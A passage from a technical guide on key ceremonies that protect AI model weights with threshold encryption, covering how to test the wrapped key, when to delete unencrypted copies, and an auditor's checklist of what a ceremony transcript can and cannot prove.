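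After a successful trial, the developer encrypts the weights and wraps the file key. A quorum then unwraps the key on a machine that already holds the unencrypted weights, so the test does not expose them on another machine. The machine decrypts the stored copy and compares its hash with the original's. If the hashes match, the developer can delete the unencrypted copies and the unwrapped file key.

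A developer who deletes the originals first may lose the model to a damaged file. IANA keeps an old root key for at least 30 days after its period of use, which leaves time to reconsider. A developer could likewise keep one offline copy of the weights for a month, but the members should not claim control of the model until that copy is deleted.

### The auditor's checklist

The auditors should not be members or work for the developer. IANA likewise bars audit staff from taking part in the multi-person control of its keys. The auditors need the full transcript, the ceremony script, the witnesses' log and the results of the trial. They should check the calculations with software from a different supplier.

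For a key that protects model weights, the group may want to restrict the full record to named auditors. It can still publish the script and the transcript's hash, so anyone who later sees the transcript can confirm that nobody has changed it.

An auditor can establish the following points from a complete transcript, including the trial:

| Claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| The enrolled members approved this record | Their signatures match the identity keys verified in person and cover the whole transcript |
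| The quorum is five | Each accepted dealer published exactly five commitments in each set, and the highest coefficients do not cancel out |
| The members agreed on one public key | The product of the accepted contributions equals the key in every signed confirmation |
| The members' shares are consistent | Every complaint has a valid answer or led to disqualification, and each member's trial decryption value has a valid proof against the commitment to that member's share |

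These checks cannot show who was behind the devices. One person with nine devices could produce a transcript that passes every test. Five real members could also pool their shares in the corridor without changing a single byte of the record. The auditor needs other evidence for the following claims, and none of it is conclusive:

| Claim | Why the transcript cannot prove it | Other evidence to seek |
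|---|---|---|
| The members did not collude | They can exchange shares outside the protocol | Witnesses who saw nine separate people, and records of members' employers and other ties |
| Nobody copied a share | A copy leaves the original unchanged | Sealed bags, access logs and regular share refreshes |
| The randomness was sound | Predictable numbers can pass every check | Reviews of the generators, and different sources of randomness for different members |
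| The devices were uncompromised | A device can follow the protocol and still leak its share | Records of purchase and storage, software hashes, and inspection by independent technicians |
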